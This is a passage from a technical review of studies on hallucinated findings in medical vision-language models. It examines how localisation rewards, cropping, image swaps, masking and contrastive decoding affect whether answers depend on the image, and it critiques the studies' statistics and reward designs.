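Hallucinated findings are laborious to count because someone has to check each statement against the image. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*, check responses phrase by phrase. A program splits each response into short clinical phrases, and a phrase counts as a hallucination if the image does not support it. Omitted findings don't count, but false reassurances do, such as "no pleural effusion" on a film that shows one. For the public datasets, two language models labelled the phrases by comparing each response with a reference answer, and the researchers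 kept the labels both agreed on. A true finding that the radiologist left out of the reference answer could therefore count as a hallucination.

### Giving the model the right box

Zhou and colleagues tested the second link by giving UMed-LVLM boxes of varying quality while it was answering. Diagnostic accuracy rose as the boxes became more accurate, then levelled off above an IoU of about 0.6. They conclude that a model needs only a fairly accurate location to benefit. If that holds generally, a reward that pushes boxes towards an IoU of 0.8, as the last stage of MedLoc-R1 does, would make the boxes more accurate without improving the diagnosis much.

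The researchers changed the box themselves, so differences in accuracy should come from the box. They similarly tested GPT-4V with and without the true location of the abnormality.

| Source | Categories | GPT-4V alone | GPT-4V with the true box | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLesion | 9 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| KidneyStone | 1 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| KVASIR | 1 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| NIH | 14 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
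| TBX11K | 1 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Average | | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.41 |

(The five accuracies with the box actually average 0.71, so the printed 0.72 is probably a small slip.)

Accuracy more than doubled, but about four fifths of the gain comes from the three sources that have only one category each, so the result supports the claim less strongly than it appears to. On the NIH chest X-rays, which have 14 possible findings, GPT-4V still gave the wrong diagnosis about two times in three with the abnormality marked.

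The box could also have helped for reasons largely unrelated to seeing the abnormality better. Every test image is abnormal, and adding a box reveals this to the model. Without a box, in one of the two cases that Zhou and colleagues print, GPT-4V responded that it could not localise a specific abnormality. In the other, it described a prominent growth but declined to give a diagnosis. A box could therefore raise the score just by getting the model to answer more often.

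The position and shape of a box also carry information. In one training example, the box around an enlarged heart covers just over half the width of the film. A model could guess "enlarged heart" from the box's four coordinates alone, and supplying them with a blank image would show how often it does. *Beyond Accuracy* uses blank images to test whether answers depend on the picture, but Zhou and colleagues do not report doing this with the supplied boxes.

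### Cropping to the right box

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested the same link in *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (VQA is visual question answering) and got the opposite result. They first measured how well existing models localise, using 418 queries they generated from the boxes in SLAKE, such as "Locate the liver". For comparison, they scored a fixed box in the centre of every image.

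| Model | Type | Acc@0.5 (%) | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | General-purpose | 17.9 | 0.24 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | General-purpose | 18.2 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.1 | General-purpose | 6.9 | 0.16 |
| GLM-4V-Plus | General-purpose | 4.3 | 0.13 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | General-purpose | 3.6 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General-purpose | 4.1 | 0.11 |
| Fixed centre box | Baseline | 2.6 | 0.10 |
| Grounding DINO | Object detector | 0.7 | 0.08 |
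| Lingshu-7B | Medical | 2.6 | 0.07 |
| MedGemma-4B | Medical | 0.0 | 0.05 |

Chen and colleagues describe all these models as "at or barely above" the centre box. This slightly understates GPT-5.5's performance, since its mean IoU is more than twice that of the centre box, but fewer than one in five of its boxes would reach an IoU of 0.5. Its mean IoU was 0.44 on the largest quarter of targets and 0.06 on the smallest. On 56 queries that named a side, such as "left kidney", GPT-5.5 never put the box in the wrong half of the image, while GPT-5.1 put it there 42 times. A model that ignored the side would be wrong about half the time, so GPT-5.1 probably confuses the patient's left with the left of the image.

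If poor localisation limits the models' accuracy, a perfect box should improve it. Chen and colleagues cropped each image to SLAKE's true box and had four of the models use the crops to answer 589 questions about organs, abnormalities, positions and sizes. The table gives accuracy on the closed questions, which have a yes-or-no or one-word answer.

| Model | Full image (%) | Cropped to the true box (%) | Change (points) |
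|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.8 | 66.8 | −18.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 78.3 | 66.8 | −11.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 72.7 | 64.3 | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.9 | 59.9 | −0.9 |

All four models did worse with the cropped image, and their scores on open questions also fell, by 3.7 to 8.6 points. The models that were best with the full image lost the most. The gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from 24 points to 7, as one would expect if the crop removed information the stronger models had been using.

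Chen and colleagues draw the same conclusion, that a crop discards the surrounding anatomy, but acknowledge they did not test it separately. The models may also perform poorly on small, oddly shaped images. Varying the amount of context around the same box, or cropping a random area of the same size, would help distinguish these explanations.

Some of the loss was probably unavoidable, because questions about position or size often depend on how one structure relates to the rest of the image, which the crop removes. Chen and colleagues report a single number for all four types of question, so readers can't tell whether the loss was as large for questions about abnormalities.

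The smaller losses may not mean much. In the cropping experiment, Gemini-2.5-Pro's score on open questions fell where the image was cropped but rose slightly over the whole SLAKE test set, from 35.4 to 36.6, so it must have risen on the questions where the image was unchanged. Chance or a change in the prompt could explain that rise, and either could also explain GPT-5.1's loss of 0.9 points. The scoring also relies on matching words and synonyms, a method no one has validated against human judgement. These problems cast little doubt on GPT-5.5's 18-point fall.

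### Why both results can hold

Zhou and colleagues added coordinates and left the image whole, while Chen and colleagues removed everything outside the box. That difference is decisive for some diagnoses. For example, radiologists judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with the width of the chest, which can't be measured from a crop around the heart.

The boxes also marked different things. Zhou and colleagues' boxes mostly surround the abnormality, so they give the model information it may not have. Chen and colleagues' boxes mark organs. If the question is whether the liver looks normal, a box around the liver adds little to the word "liver", and the model still has to find any lesion inside it. The supplied box gave GPT-4V a strong hint without removing context, whereas cropping removed a lot of context and gave the models only a weak hint.

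There are also ways to direct a model to an area without cutting the image. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?*, first measured whether eight medical models attend to the relevant area. (MLLM stands for multimodal large language model.) With three clinicians, they built a set of about 28,000 questions, each with a box around the structure or lesion it concerns. Their main measure is the attention ratio:

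$$\text{attention ratio} = \frac{\text{share of attention inside the box}}{\text{share of the image inside the box}}$$

The ratio is 1.5 if a box covers 10 per cent of an image and receives 15 per cent of the attention. All eight models had lower ratios on medical images than on everyday photographs, and so did LLaVA-v1.5, a general-purpose model. The ratio can't exceed 2 for a box that fills half the image but can reach 20 for one that fills a twentieth, so differences in box size could distort the comparison. Two other measures, which also depend on how the attention is spread within the box, gave the same result.

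Liu and colleagues then used the attention of the model's most visually sensitive components to decide which areas matter, and blocked the model's attention to the rest. The method needs no training or annotated boxes. They report better results on six sets of medical questions totalling over 110,000 questions. This suggests that directing a model's attention can improve its answers when the method doesn't crop the image tightly, but the improvement is again in answering questions, not in the rate of hallucinated findings.

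### Better boxes, much the same answers

Supplying a box or blocking attention changes what the model works with when it answers, whereas a reward changes the model in training. Chen and colleagues also ran a training experiment, using SFT rather than a reward. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 7,765 questions and answers from SLAKE and VQA-RAD. The first version trained on these alone. The second also trained on requests to locate an organ, paired with boxes that the researchers had shuffled so that they were wrong. The third also trained on requests of this kind, but with the true boxes, and these 1,391 examples made up about 15 per cent of its training data.

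| Training | Readable boxes | Mean IoU | Open questions | Closed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not given | 0.11 | 37.2 | 64.6 |
| Answers only | 0 of 418 | none | 80.0 | 77.1 |
| Answers and shuffled boxes | 418 of 418 | 0.02 | 80.3 | 79.7 |
| Answers and true boxes | not given | 0.39 | 83.0 | 78.4 |

The last two columns give the scores on SLAKE questions, in per cent. After training on answers alone, the model stopped producing boxes and, when asked to locate a structure, replied with phrases such as "Left Lung". A developer who looked only at the answer scores would see a large improvement and miss this loss. Training on shuffled boxes taught the model to write coordinates again, but the coordinates were useless. Training on the true boxes restored localisation to well above the level of any untrained model in the study.

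Chen and colleagues report a mean IoU of 0.39 for the model trained on true boxes, but 81 of the 168 test images also appear in the training data. On the other 87 they report 0.36, which is a fairer measure of how well the model localises abnormalities in new scans. If the queries are spread evenly over the images, the mean IoU on the 81 repeated images was about 0.42. Memorisation of the training images therefore explains only a small part of the gain.

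Chen and colleagues present this as good news, because a developer can have good answers and good boxes in the same model. It gives less support to the idea that better localisation produces better answers. The models trained on shuffled and true boxes differed only in whether the boxes were right. With true boxes, the mean IoU was 0.39 rather than 0.02, the score on open questions was 2.7 points higher, and the score on closed questions was 1.3 points lower. Chance could explain both score differences, since a second run of the answers-only training scored 83.0 and 80.1, three points above the first on both measures. On VQA-RAD, the model with true boxes scored slightly lower than the one with shuffled boxes on both kinds of question.

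So a model can learn where organs are without using that knowledge when it answers. The result may not apply to a reward for marking lesions, particularly if the model has to state the location and the diagnosis in the same response. But it does show that a developer can't assume a model will give better answers because it draws better boxes.

### Counting what is not there

The closest thing to a controlled count of hallucinations comes from outside medicine. In *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?*, Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024) trained models to describe everyday photographs, with and without two additional tasks. In one, the model converted descriptions into bounding boxes and bounding boxes into descriptions. In the other, it wrote captions with a box for each object it mentioned. Training data and procedure were otherwise the same for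 all versions.

They then measured what share of the objects named in each model's captions were not in the photograph. The photographs came from MSCOCO, which the models had trained on, and Objects365, which was not in their training data. The last row in the table is for a version of Vicuna with a different network between the vision encoder and the language model.

| Language model | MSCOCO, no grounding tasks | MSCOCO, both tasks | Objects365, no grounding tasks | Objects365, both tasks |
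|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 3.84% | 3.63% | 14.51% | 12.48% |
| Phi-3 | 3.28% | 3.68% | 12.99% | 12.27% |
| Vicuna | 3.68% | 3.64% | 12.44% | 12.60% |
| Vicuna, other connector | 4.73% | 5.15% | 15.82% | 16.68% |

The average hallucinated share barely changed, from 3.9 to 4.0 per cent on MSCOCO and from 13.9 to 13.5 per cent on Objects365, although localisation improved a good deal. Llama-3 improved by two points on Objects365, but the second version of Vicuna got worse by almost one. Adding the caption task to the box task raised the share of Vicuna's boxes that passed at an IoU of 0.5 from 62 to 74 per cent on one standard test.

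When the trained models wrote boxes into their captions at the time of use, the hallucinated share on Objects365 fell in all eight comparisons, by at most 2.4 points, but the captions also named fewer objects. Geigle and colleagues' examples show that captions with boxes can still contain hallucinations. In one caption, the Vicuna model trained on both tasks described a woman who was not in the picture and drew a box for her. In another, it drew a correct box around a rhinoceros but called the animal an elephant. In a third, it correctly boxed an apple but wrongly described it as peeled. A medical model could make the same mistakes by boxing healthy lung as pneumonia, calling fluid a tumour, or describing a small effusion as large.

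In their yes-or-no tests, the effect of training on the box task depended on which absent objects they asked about. Training lowered Llama-3's accuracy from 83 to 76 per cent when the absent objects were chosen at random from the Objects365 test, but raised it from 66 to 72 per cent when they were objects that usually accompany the ones in the picture. The most likely explanation is that the model had become readier to say no, which helps when an absent object would fit the scene but also leads the model to deny objects that are present. In medicine, that would mean fewer hallucinated findings and more missed ones, so a study needs to count both.

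The result is limited evidence about rewards for medical image models, because Geigle and colleagues used supervised training on photographs. They also used less data than many other projects, and they say that an effect might appear at a larger scale. Unlike supervised training, a reward scores the model's own outputs. It could penalise hallucinations if its designers included a term for them, which an IoU score alone lacks.

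The nearest medical test is a benchmark called HEAL-MedVQA, which Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Before Answering*, built from 67,000 questions about chest X-rays. Some of the yes-or-no questions ask about a disease that is absent from the named part of the chest, and a "yes" to one of these is a hallucinated finding. Another test starts from questions to which the model correctly answered "yes", then replaces the disease or the location so that the right answer becomes "no". The score is the share of answers that change accordingly. (A companion test alters the image instead.)

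Nguyen and colleagues also trained a model to outline the relevant part of the chest before answering. Their method, LobA, then strengthens the model's attention to the outlined area and favours the words that become more likely as a result. They report that it did up to 5.44 per cent better than recent models and was the most robust to changes in the question and the image. This is encouraging, because the benchmark includes questions about absent diseases. But LobA combines supervised training with two changes to how the model generates its answer, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from learning to localise. Like the boxes that Musinguzi and colleagues used, LobA's outlines mark regions of anatomy, not lesions.

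Their results for Prompt Highlighter, an older method that increases a model's attention to an area a person has marked, isolate the effect of emphasis a little better. It raised the precision of LLaVA-Med, a medical vision-language model, from 0.712 to 0.754 on questions from MIMIC-CXR and from 0.708 to 0.725 on those from VinDr-CXR. If precision has its usual meaning here, the share of "yes" answers that were wrong fell from 29 to 25 per cent on the first set and from 29 to 27.5 per cent on the second. The model caught about the same share of true findings, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from a general tendency to answer yes less often. These figures call for some caution because the table gives LLaVA-Med an F1 of 0.722 on MIMIC-CXR, above both its precision and its recall, which is arithmetically impossible.

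Even perfect localisation would leave some hallucinated findings in place. *MedHEval* (2025), another benchmark, separates errors in reading the image from those caused by a lack of medical knowledge and those caused by missing clinical context. A model that correctly boxes a shadow at the base of the right lung may still call fluid pneumonia because it lacks the medical knowledge to distinguish them, or describe the fluid as new without having seen an earlier scan. *PROVE* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, cites *MedHEval*'s finding that no single remedy worked across all these types of error.

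Most localisation training also uses only queries whose target is in the image, so an IoU reward doesn't teach the model to judge whether a finding is present. *LocAnyMed* (2026) describes one alternative, in which some queries name something that is not in the image and the correct output is an explicit "none" instead of a box.

UMed-LVLM, MedGround-R1, MedLoc-R1, RadVLM and Echo-α were all trained with a localisation reward, but none of the papers that introduced them compares the rate of hallucinated findings with and without that reward. Unless a controlled test exists elsewhere, the claim that such rewards reduce hallucinated findings is a reasonable hypothesis. The results from Geigle and colleagues and from Chen and colleagues' training experiment give reason to doubt that the effect is large.

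The question could be tested without much difficulty by training two models on the same data with the same reinforcement learning, except that only one would be rewarded for localisation. Radiologists who did not know which model wrote which report would then count the false and missed findings on a mix of normal and abnormal scans. If 20 per cent of reports contained a hallucinated finding and the reward cut that to 15 per cent, detecting the difference would take about 900 reports from each model (at 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power). That is several times the 210 samples that physicians reviewed for DeepMedix-R1. A thorough study would also repeat the training to allow for differences between runs.

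## Can a reward make the answer depend on the image?

The wording of a question alone can suggest both the answer and where to draw the box. Users are more likely to ask "Is there fluid at the base of the right lung?" about films that show the fluid, so a model that always says "yes" and draws a box over the right lung base will often get both right, and a localisation reward would give the box full credit.

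Researchers measure image dependence by keeping the question the same and removing the scan, replacing it with a blank one, or swapping in another patient's.

### Answers about missing images

Asadi and colleagues sent models questions about images in 20 categories but attached no images. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models tested described the missing image, with no sign of doubt, more than 60 per cent of the time on average. For most models the rate reached 90 to 100 per cent when the prompt included extra instructions of a kind common in benchmarks.

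When a model invents a missing medical image, it tends to report disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image without supplying any, 200 times for each kind. The model often answered "normal", but it named a disease more often, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a photograph of someone's skin fails to upload, the user could still receive a diagnosis of melanoma.

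When a model does receive the image, it is harder to judge how much the image influenced the answer, because an answer based on the scan can read the same as one based on the question. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore compares each model's answers with and without the image, and treats the result as indirect evidence of how the model reached its answers.

Asadi and colleagues made a similar comparison using accuracy. On six benchmarks, four leading models kept on average 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy without the images, and the medical benchmarks were at the upper end of that range. Some of this retained accuracy comes from chance. A model that scores 60 per cent on yes-or-no questions with the image would average 50 per cent by guessing at random, which is 83 per cent of its original score.

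Removing the image measures a model's default answer as well as its dependence on the image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, gave three vision-language models random noise or a photograph of a cat in place of a chest X-ray. Whenever the models answered a question about whether a finding was present, they answered "no", so their accuracy was the share of those questions for which "no" was correct.

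*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that training a model to refuse blank images eliminated invented descriptions of them. Most of the remaining failures occurred when the model received a real image of the right kind but not the one the question was about, such as another patient's chest film. The trained model also refused some valid images.

### Swapping one image for another

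*Beyond Accuracy*, published in March 2026, tests whether reinforcement learning makes a model's answers depend less on the image. It compares three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One had no medical training, and the other two were trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, one on medical questions without images and the other on medical questions with images. Each version answered 100 questions from each of PathVQA, PMC-VQA, SLAKE and VQA-RAD. It answered all 400 separately with the real image, a plain grey image and a different image from the same benchmark.

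| Training | Accuracy, real image | Accuracy, grey image | Accuracy, swapped image | Answers that changed with the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions without images | 56.2% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Questions with images | 58.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% | 39.8% |

After training with images, accuracy rose by 2.3 points with the right image and by 5 points with the wrong one, while the share of answers that changed when the image did fell by 8.4 points. Better guessing from the question could therefore account for the whole improvement.

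The study also looks at the reasoning that the models wrote before answering. A program checks whether the reasoning describes something visual that the question did not mention, such as an irregular edge. The hallucinated visual reasoning rate is the share of responses that meet two conditions:

$$\text{HVRR} = P(\text{new visual claim and same answer after the swap})$$

It was 38 per cent for the untrained model, 40 per cent after training without images and 43 per cent after training with them. (An algorithm in the appendix divides by the number of responses with a visual claim instead, but these figures follow the formula above.)

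The rate of hallucinated reasoning includes some correct reasoning. If the real film and the swapped one both show fluid, a model can describe the fluid correctly in each and rightly answer "yes" twice, and the program will still count this as hallucinated. The rate also adds little to the simpler measure. In the model trained with images, 60.2 per cent of all answers stayed the same after the swap, as did 60.9 per cent of those that came with a new visual claim, so a detailed description of the image was no sign that the answer depended on it.

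The fall in changed answers is better supported than the rise in accuracy. The share of changed answers fell on all four benchmarks, and the standard error of the 8.4-point fall is at most about 3.5 points if the 400 questions are a random sample. Accuracy rose on two benchmarks and fell on the other two, and in later work Zafar and colleagues found that the 95 per cent interval for the overall gain includes zero.

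Results for single benchmarks are weaker still. On PathVQA, the model trained without images scored 65 per cent with the wrong images and 56 per cent with the right ones. The interval for the difference runs from 21 points worse to 5 points better with the right images, so the result doesn't establish that they hindered the model. The intervals for the other two models on PathVQA also include zero.

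Changed answers can also become less common for a harmless reason, if the model has become less erratic. On VQA-RAD, the share of changed answers fell from 43 to 29 per cent after training with images, but the loss of accuracy from a swap grew from 9 points to 17. When the model did change its answer, the change was more often from right to wrong, as one would expect if it was using the image. But over all four benchmarks, the loss of accuracy shrank along with the number of changes.

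### Swaps that control the right answer

If the image is swapped at random, we can't know whether the answer should change. Lotfinia and colleagues solved this with two kinds of swap. The new chest film has either the same label as the original for the finding in question, so the answer should stay the same, or the opposite label, so the answer should change. The table shows the share of initially correct answers that changed, with accuracy on all 2,548 yes-or-no questions for comparison.

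| Model | Accuracy | Changed, same label | Changed, opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| MedGemma-27B-text, given no images | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

A perfect reader would score 0 and 100 in the last two columns. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. Mistral's answers changed about as often when they should have stayed the same as when they should have changed. With only a single random swap, those changes would have looked like evidence that it used the image. Gemma, Qwen and MedGemma-1.5 use the image, but around half of their correct answers stayed the same after a swap that should have reversed them.

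None of these models, and none in *Beyond Accuracy*, is known to have been trained with a localisation reward. There seems to be no published image-swap test of a model that was, which is a serious gap because the case for these rewards depends on the result. The reward should at least make the box depend on the image, because lesions vary in position and a model cannot match them closely by guessing. But the answer may not come to depend on the image as well. In Chen and colleagues' training experiment, the answers hardly improved even though the boxes did.

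The closest evidence is a correlation in *UniReason-Med* (2026), which found that answers were more often correct when the model's boxes overlapped better with the true area. But a large, obvious tumour makes both the box and the answer easier to get right, so the correlation would appear even if the model produced each independently. To settle whether the reward makes the answer depend on the image, researchers could train two versions of one model, with and without the localisation reward, then swap the images given to each and record changes in the box and the answer separately.

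### A reward for changing the answer

Another approach is to reward image dependence directly. In July 2026 Zafar and colleagues, who include all three researchers behind *Beyond Accuracy*, published CORAL, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained with GRPO to give different answers to different images. For each training question, a program searches for an image that closely resembles the original but has a different correct answer. The reward is

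$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct on the real image}] + 0.5 \times \mathbf{1}[\text{different answer on the similar image}]$$

Each bracketed term is again 1 or 0. Suppose the question asks where the pneumonia is, and the real film shows it in the right lower lobe while the similar film shows it in the left lower lobe.

| Answer on the real film | Answer on the similar film | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right lower lobe | Left lower lobe | 1.5 |
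| Right lower lobe | Left upper lobe | 1.5 |
| Right lower lobe | Right lower lobe | 1.0 |
| Left upper lobe | Right upper lobe | 0.5 |
| Left upper lobe | Left upper lobe | 0 |

The program never checks the answer on the similar film, so two different wrong answers earn 0.5. A correct answer always earns more than a wrong one, but that doesn't help when every sampled answer is wrong. If two of four wrong answers change with the film, the rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. GRPO turns these into advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as it would give two correct answers and two wrong ones. A model could also earn the extra 0.5 by responding to something irrelevant, such as the film's brightness.

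The search for similar images adds another problem because the rule, as published, seems to compare the answer to the original question with the answer to whatever question came with the other image. If the original question is "Is there an effusion?" (yes) and the other image came with "Is the heart enlarged?" (no), the answers differ, but both images may show an effusion. The reward then favours changing a correct "yes" to a wrong "no". Similarity between the paired images averages 0.967, on a scale where 1 means the comparison network represents both images identically. Some pairs reach 1.00, so a few may be copies of the same picture.

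Zafar and colleagues tested CORAL on 100 questions from each of the same four benchmarks. In this test, they describe "shuffling" as cutting the image into small squares and rearranging them at random.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Trained on correct answers with images | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, real image | 56.5% | 58.8% | 63.3% |
| Accuracy, blank image | 43.5% | 46.3% | 51.0% |
| Accuracy, shuffled image | 43.8% | 48.8% | 46.8% |
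| Accuracy, no image | 34.5% | 54.8% | 50.8% |
| Wrong on the real image, right on the shuffled one | 14.0% | 13.3% | 6.0% |
| Same answer on both | 51.8% | 60.3% | 69.8% |

CORAL's accuracy was 6.7 points higher than the original model's, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.75 to 12.5. The share of cases that were wrong on the real image but right on the shuffled one fell by 8.0 points, with an interval from 4.25 to 11.75. Zafar and colleagues call these cases visual hallucinations, although the measure doesn't involve checking any finding against the image.

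The other rows are less favourable. Accuracy rose by 7.5 points with a blank image, slightly more than with the real one, so most or all of the gain could come from the questions. CORAL gave the same answer to the real and shuffled images 69.8 per cent of the time, compared with 51.8 per cent for the original model. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that this result counts against their method.

CORAL's answers changed much less often when the image was shuffled, which also helps to explain the fall in "hallucinations", since an answer must change to be wrong on the real image and right on the shuffled one. If the same share of changes had gone in this direction, the rate would still have dropped from 14.0 to about 8.8 per cent, which accounts for around five of the eight points. The rest is a real improvement in the pattern of changes. By the same arithmetic, about 75 per cent of CORAL's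 changes were from right to wrong when the image was shuffled, against 55 per cent for the original model.

The comparison can't show what the extra reward contributed. CORAL was trained on questions from PMC-VQA, PathVQA and SLAKE, which also supplied three of the four tests, and no version was trained on the same questions with a reward for correct answers alone. CORAL also answers directly, while the other models write out their reasoning first. Long reasoning may reach a different conclusion after any change to the image, which would make those models look more sensitive than they are.

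On VQA-RAD, the only test whose source was not in the training data, CORAL's accuracy rose by 6 points, with an interval from a 6-point drop to an 18-point gain. The share of cases it answered correctly only with the shuffled image fell by 14 points, the largest drop among the four tests.

### Matching figures for different tests

*Beyond Accuracy* and the CORAL paper both report a measure called image sensitivity, but they define it in opposite ways. *Beyond Accuracy* uses the share of answers that change, so higher is better, while the CORAL paper uses the share that stay the same, so lower is better. For the model trained with images, the values are 39.8 and 60.3 per cent respectively, which add up to 100 apart from rounding.

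For the three models that appear in both *Beyond Accuracy* and the CORAL paper, the accuracies on real, blank and shuffled images match after rounding, but the papers describe different shuffling tests. *Beyond Accuracy* defines a shuffled image as another image from the same benchmark, such as a chest X-ray in place of an abdominal CT scan. Cohere Labs Community's summary of that study, *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, likewise refers to "a completely different image". The CORAL paper describes the same image with its squares rearranged. Two different tests would be very unlikely to produce the same figures, so both papers probably use the same set of results and one of the descriptions is wrong.

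A scrambled CT scan still has the grey tones and texture of a CT scan, so a model could correctly identify the type of scan from it. Keeping the same answer after scrambling is therefore less worrying than keeping it when the scan is replaced with another patient's.

### Comparing the report with the image

VALOR, a training method for chest X-ray reports, rewards agreement between the report and the image. Bose, Rajendran and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Alignment of Medical Vision-Language Models for Grounded Radiology Report Generation*, first train the model by reinforcement learning to match reference reports. In a second stage, a separate network that already recognises diseases on chest X-rays converts the film and each sampled report into comparable lists of numbers. A program ranks the reports by how similar their lists are to the film's. With $z$ reports, the visual reward is

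$$r_{\text{vis}} = 1 - \frac{\text{rank} - 1}{z - 1}$$

Four reports with similarities of 0.30, 0.29, 0.28 and 0.27 are ranked and receive rewards of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Tiny differences in similarity can therefore change the reward a lot, as with MedGround-R1's similarity reward. Half of the total reward comes from this ranking and half from the match with the reference report.

This reward depends on the film, unlike a comparison of two texts. But it can only be as good as the network that provides the similarities. If that network associates a pacemaker with heart failure, for example, the model can learn to do the same.

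The visual stage brought small gains. An F1 score for 14 conditions rose from 55.8 to 57.2 on IU X-ray and from 61.9 to 63.7 on MIMIC-CXR. The GREEN score rose from 0.32 to 0.34 on IU X-ray and from 0.26 to 0.29 on MIMIC-CXR. Training failed to converge with the visual reward alone, and Bose and colleagues report that giving it too much weight reduced the reports to disease terms.

Bose and colleagues show attention maps for two cases as evidence that the model uses the right areas. In both cases, attention is more concentrated on the diseased lung after the visual stage. The researchers do not swap or remove the films to see whether the reports change.

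### Why attention is not enough

A patch can have a high weight in an attention map and still have little effect on the answer. The network multiplies each patch's weight by a separate list of numbers for that patch, then adds up the results. If those numbers do little to make one word more likely than another, the patch has little effect on the next word.

Suppose the wording of a question adds 5 points to a model's score for "pneumonia" over "no pneumonia", and the image patches over a shadow in the lung add 0.2. The attention map could show most of the attention on the shadow, but covering the shadow would not change the answer. Attention may also move to the right lower lobe because the model has just written "right lower lobe". These objections apply equally to UMed-LVLM's attention reward, even with its formula corrected.

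Covering the area is a more direct test. Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the box a radiologist had drawn around a finding, then an area of the same size elsewhere, usually its mirror image on the other side of the chest. The table shows the share of correct answers that changed.

| Model | Marked area covered | Matching area covered |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% |
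| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% |

Covering the marked area clearly affected the first two models' answers, but most correct answers stayed the same. Some of those answers may still have been supported by the image, because a finding can have signs outside its box. When two radiologists read 100 of the same films with the marked area covered, 38.4 per cent of one's correct answers changed, but only 13.3 per cent of the other's. The models' confidence did not indicate which answers depended on the marked area. On average, all three models were slightly more confident in answers that did not change when it was covered.

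The boxes were part of the difficulty. They came from MS-CXR, the dataset that MedGround-R1 trained on. Two radiologists reviewed 120 of them. One judged that 58 covered the main location of the finding, and the other judged that 47 did. A localisation reward based on boxes like these would sometimes reinforce marking the wrong place.

Zou and colleagues use the same idea to check individual statements. A program finds the area of the image that each phrase in a response seems to refer to, disrupts that area and asks the model the question again. They use the area to test whether the phrase is based on the image, and do not treat finding it as proof.

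### Rewards and decoding that compare two images

A reward could combine a box with this kind of test by giving the model a higher score when its answer depends on the area inside the box. *VisualFLIP* (2026) sketches such a reward outside medicine. A program masks the important area and measures how much the model's word probabilities change. Responses with larger changes receive a larger reward, which is added to the reward for a correct answer. This improved both of the study's measures on three of four question categories, compared with rewarding correct answers alone. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) used a similar training objective earlier, with masks that covered about 60 per cent of the image and did not require a box.

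A larger change doesn't have to mean better use of the image. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 with the real image and 0.5 with the masked one. Training could widen the gap from 0.1 to 0.4 by lowering the masked-image probability to 0.2 while the real-image probability stays at 0.6. The model would seem to depend more on the image but would be no better at reading it. *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility* (2026), an audit of medical models, raises this possibility and recommends reporting the two scores separately. Even if a model improves on medical questions, the improvement might not come from better use of the image. *SIVA-RL* (2026) points out that the questions often include clinical notes, laboratory results and other clues that are not in the image.

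VGS-Decoding makes the comparison while the model is answering and involves no training. Kolli, Dukre and colleagues (2026), in *VGS-Decoding*, run the model on the real image and on a copy with added noise. For each possible next token, they calculate a visual grounding score from its two probabilities:

$$\text{VGS} = \frac{P_{\text{real}} - P_{\text{noisy}}}{P_{\text{real}} + P_{\text{noisy}}}$$

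At the default setting, they multiply the token's original probability by 1 + VGS or 0.01, whichever is larger. Suppose a model is about to name a lung. It gives "left" a probability of 0.45 with either image, and "right" 0.40 with the real image but 0.10 with the noisy one. The scores are 0 for "left" and 0.6 for "right", so "left" stays at 0.45 while "right" rises to 0.40 × 1.6 = 0.64. The model now answers "right", the word the image made more likely.

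The method improved overall scores for all three medical models on both tests that Kolli and colleagues used. MedGemma's score on VQA-RAD rose from 56.3 to 64.5. CheXagent gained 0.9 points on VQA-RAD and 0.1 on a set of chest X-ray questions. Some of MedGemma's gain may not come from greater use of the image, because DoLA, an older method that compares layers of the network and does not use the noisy copy, raised its VQA-RAD score to 63.4.

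Kolli and colleagues present their method as a way to reduce hallucinations, but they measure accuracy and the recall of words from reference answers, not the rate of hallucinated findings. The method strengthens whatever the model infers from the image, including its mistakes. If a model mistakes a skin fold for the edge of a collapsed lung, adding noise to the image may make "pneumothorax" less likely, and the method will then make that false finding more likely on the original film.

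### Erasing the lesion

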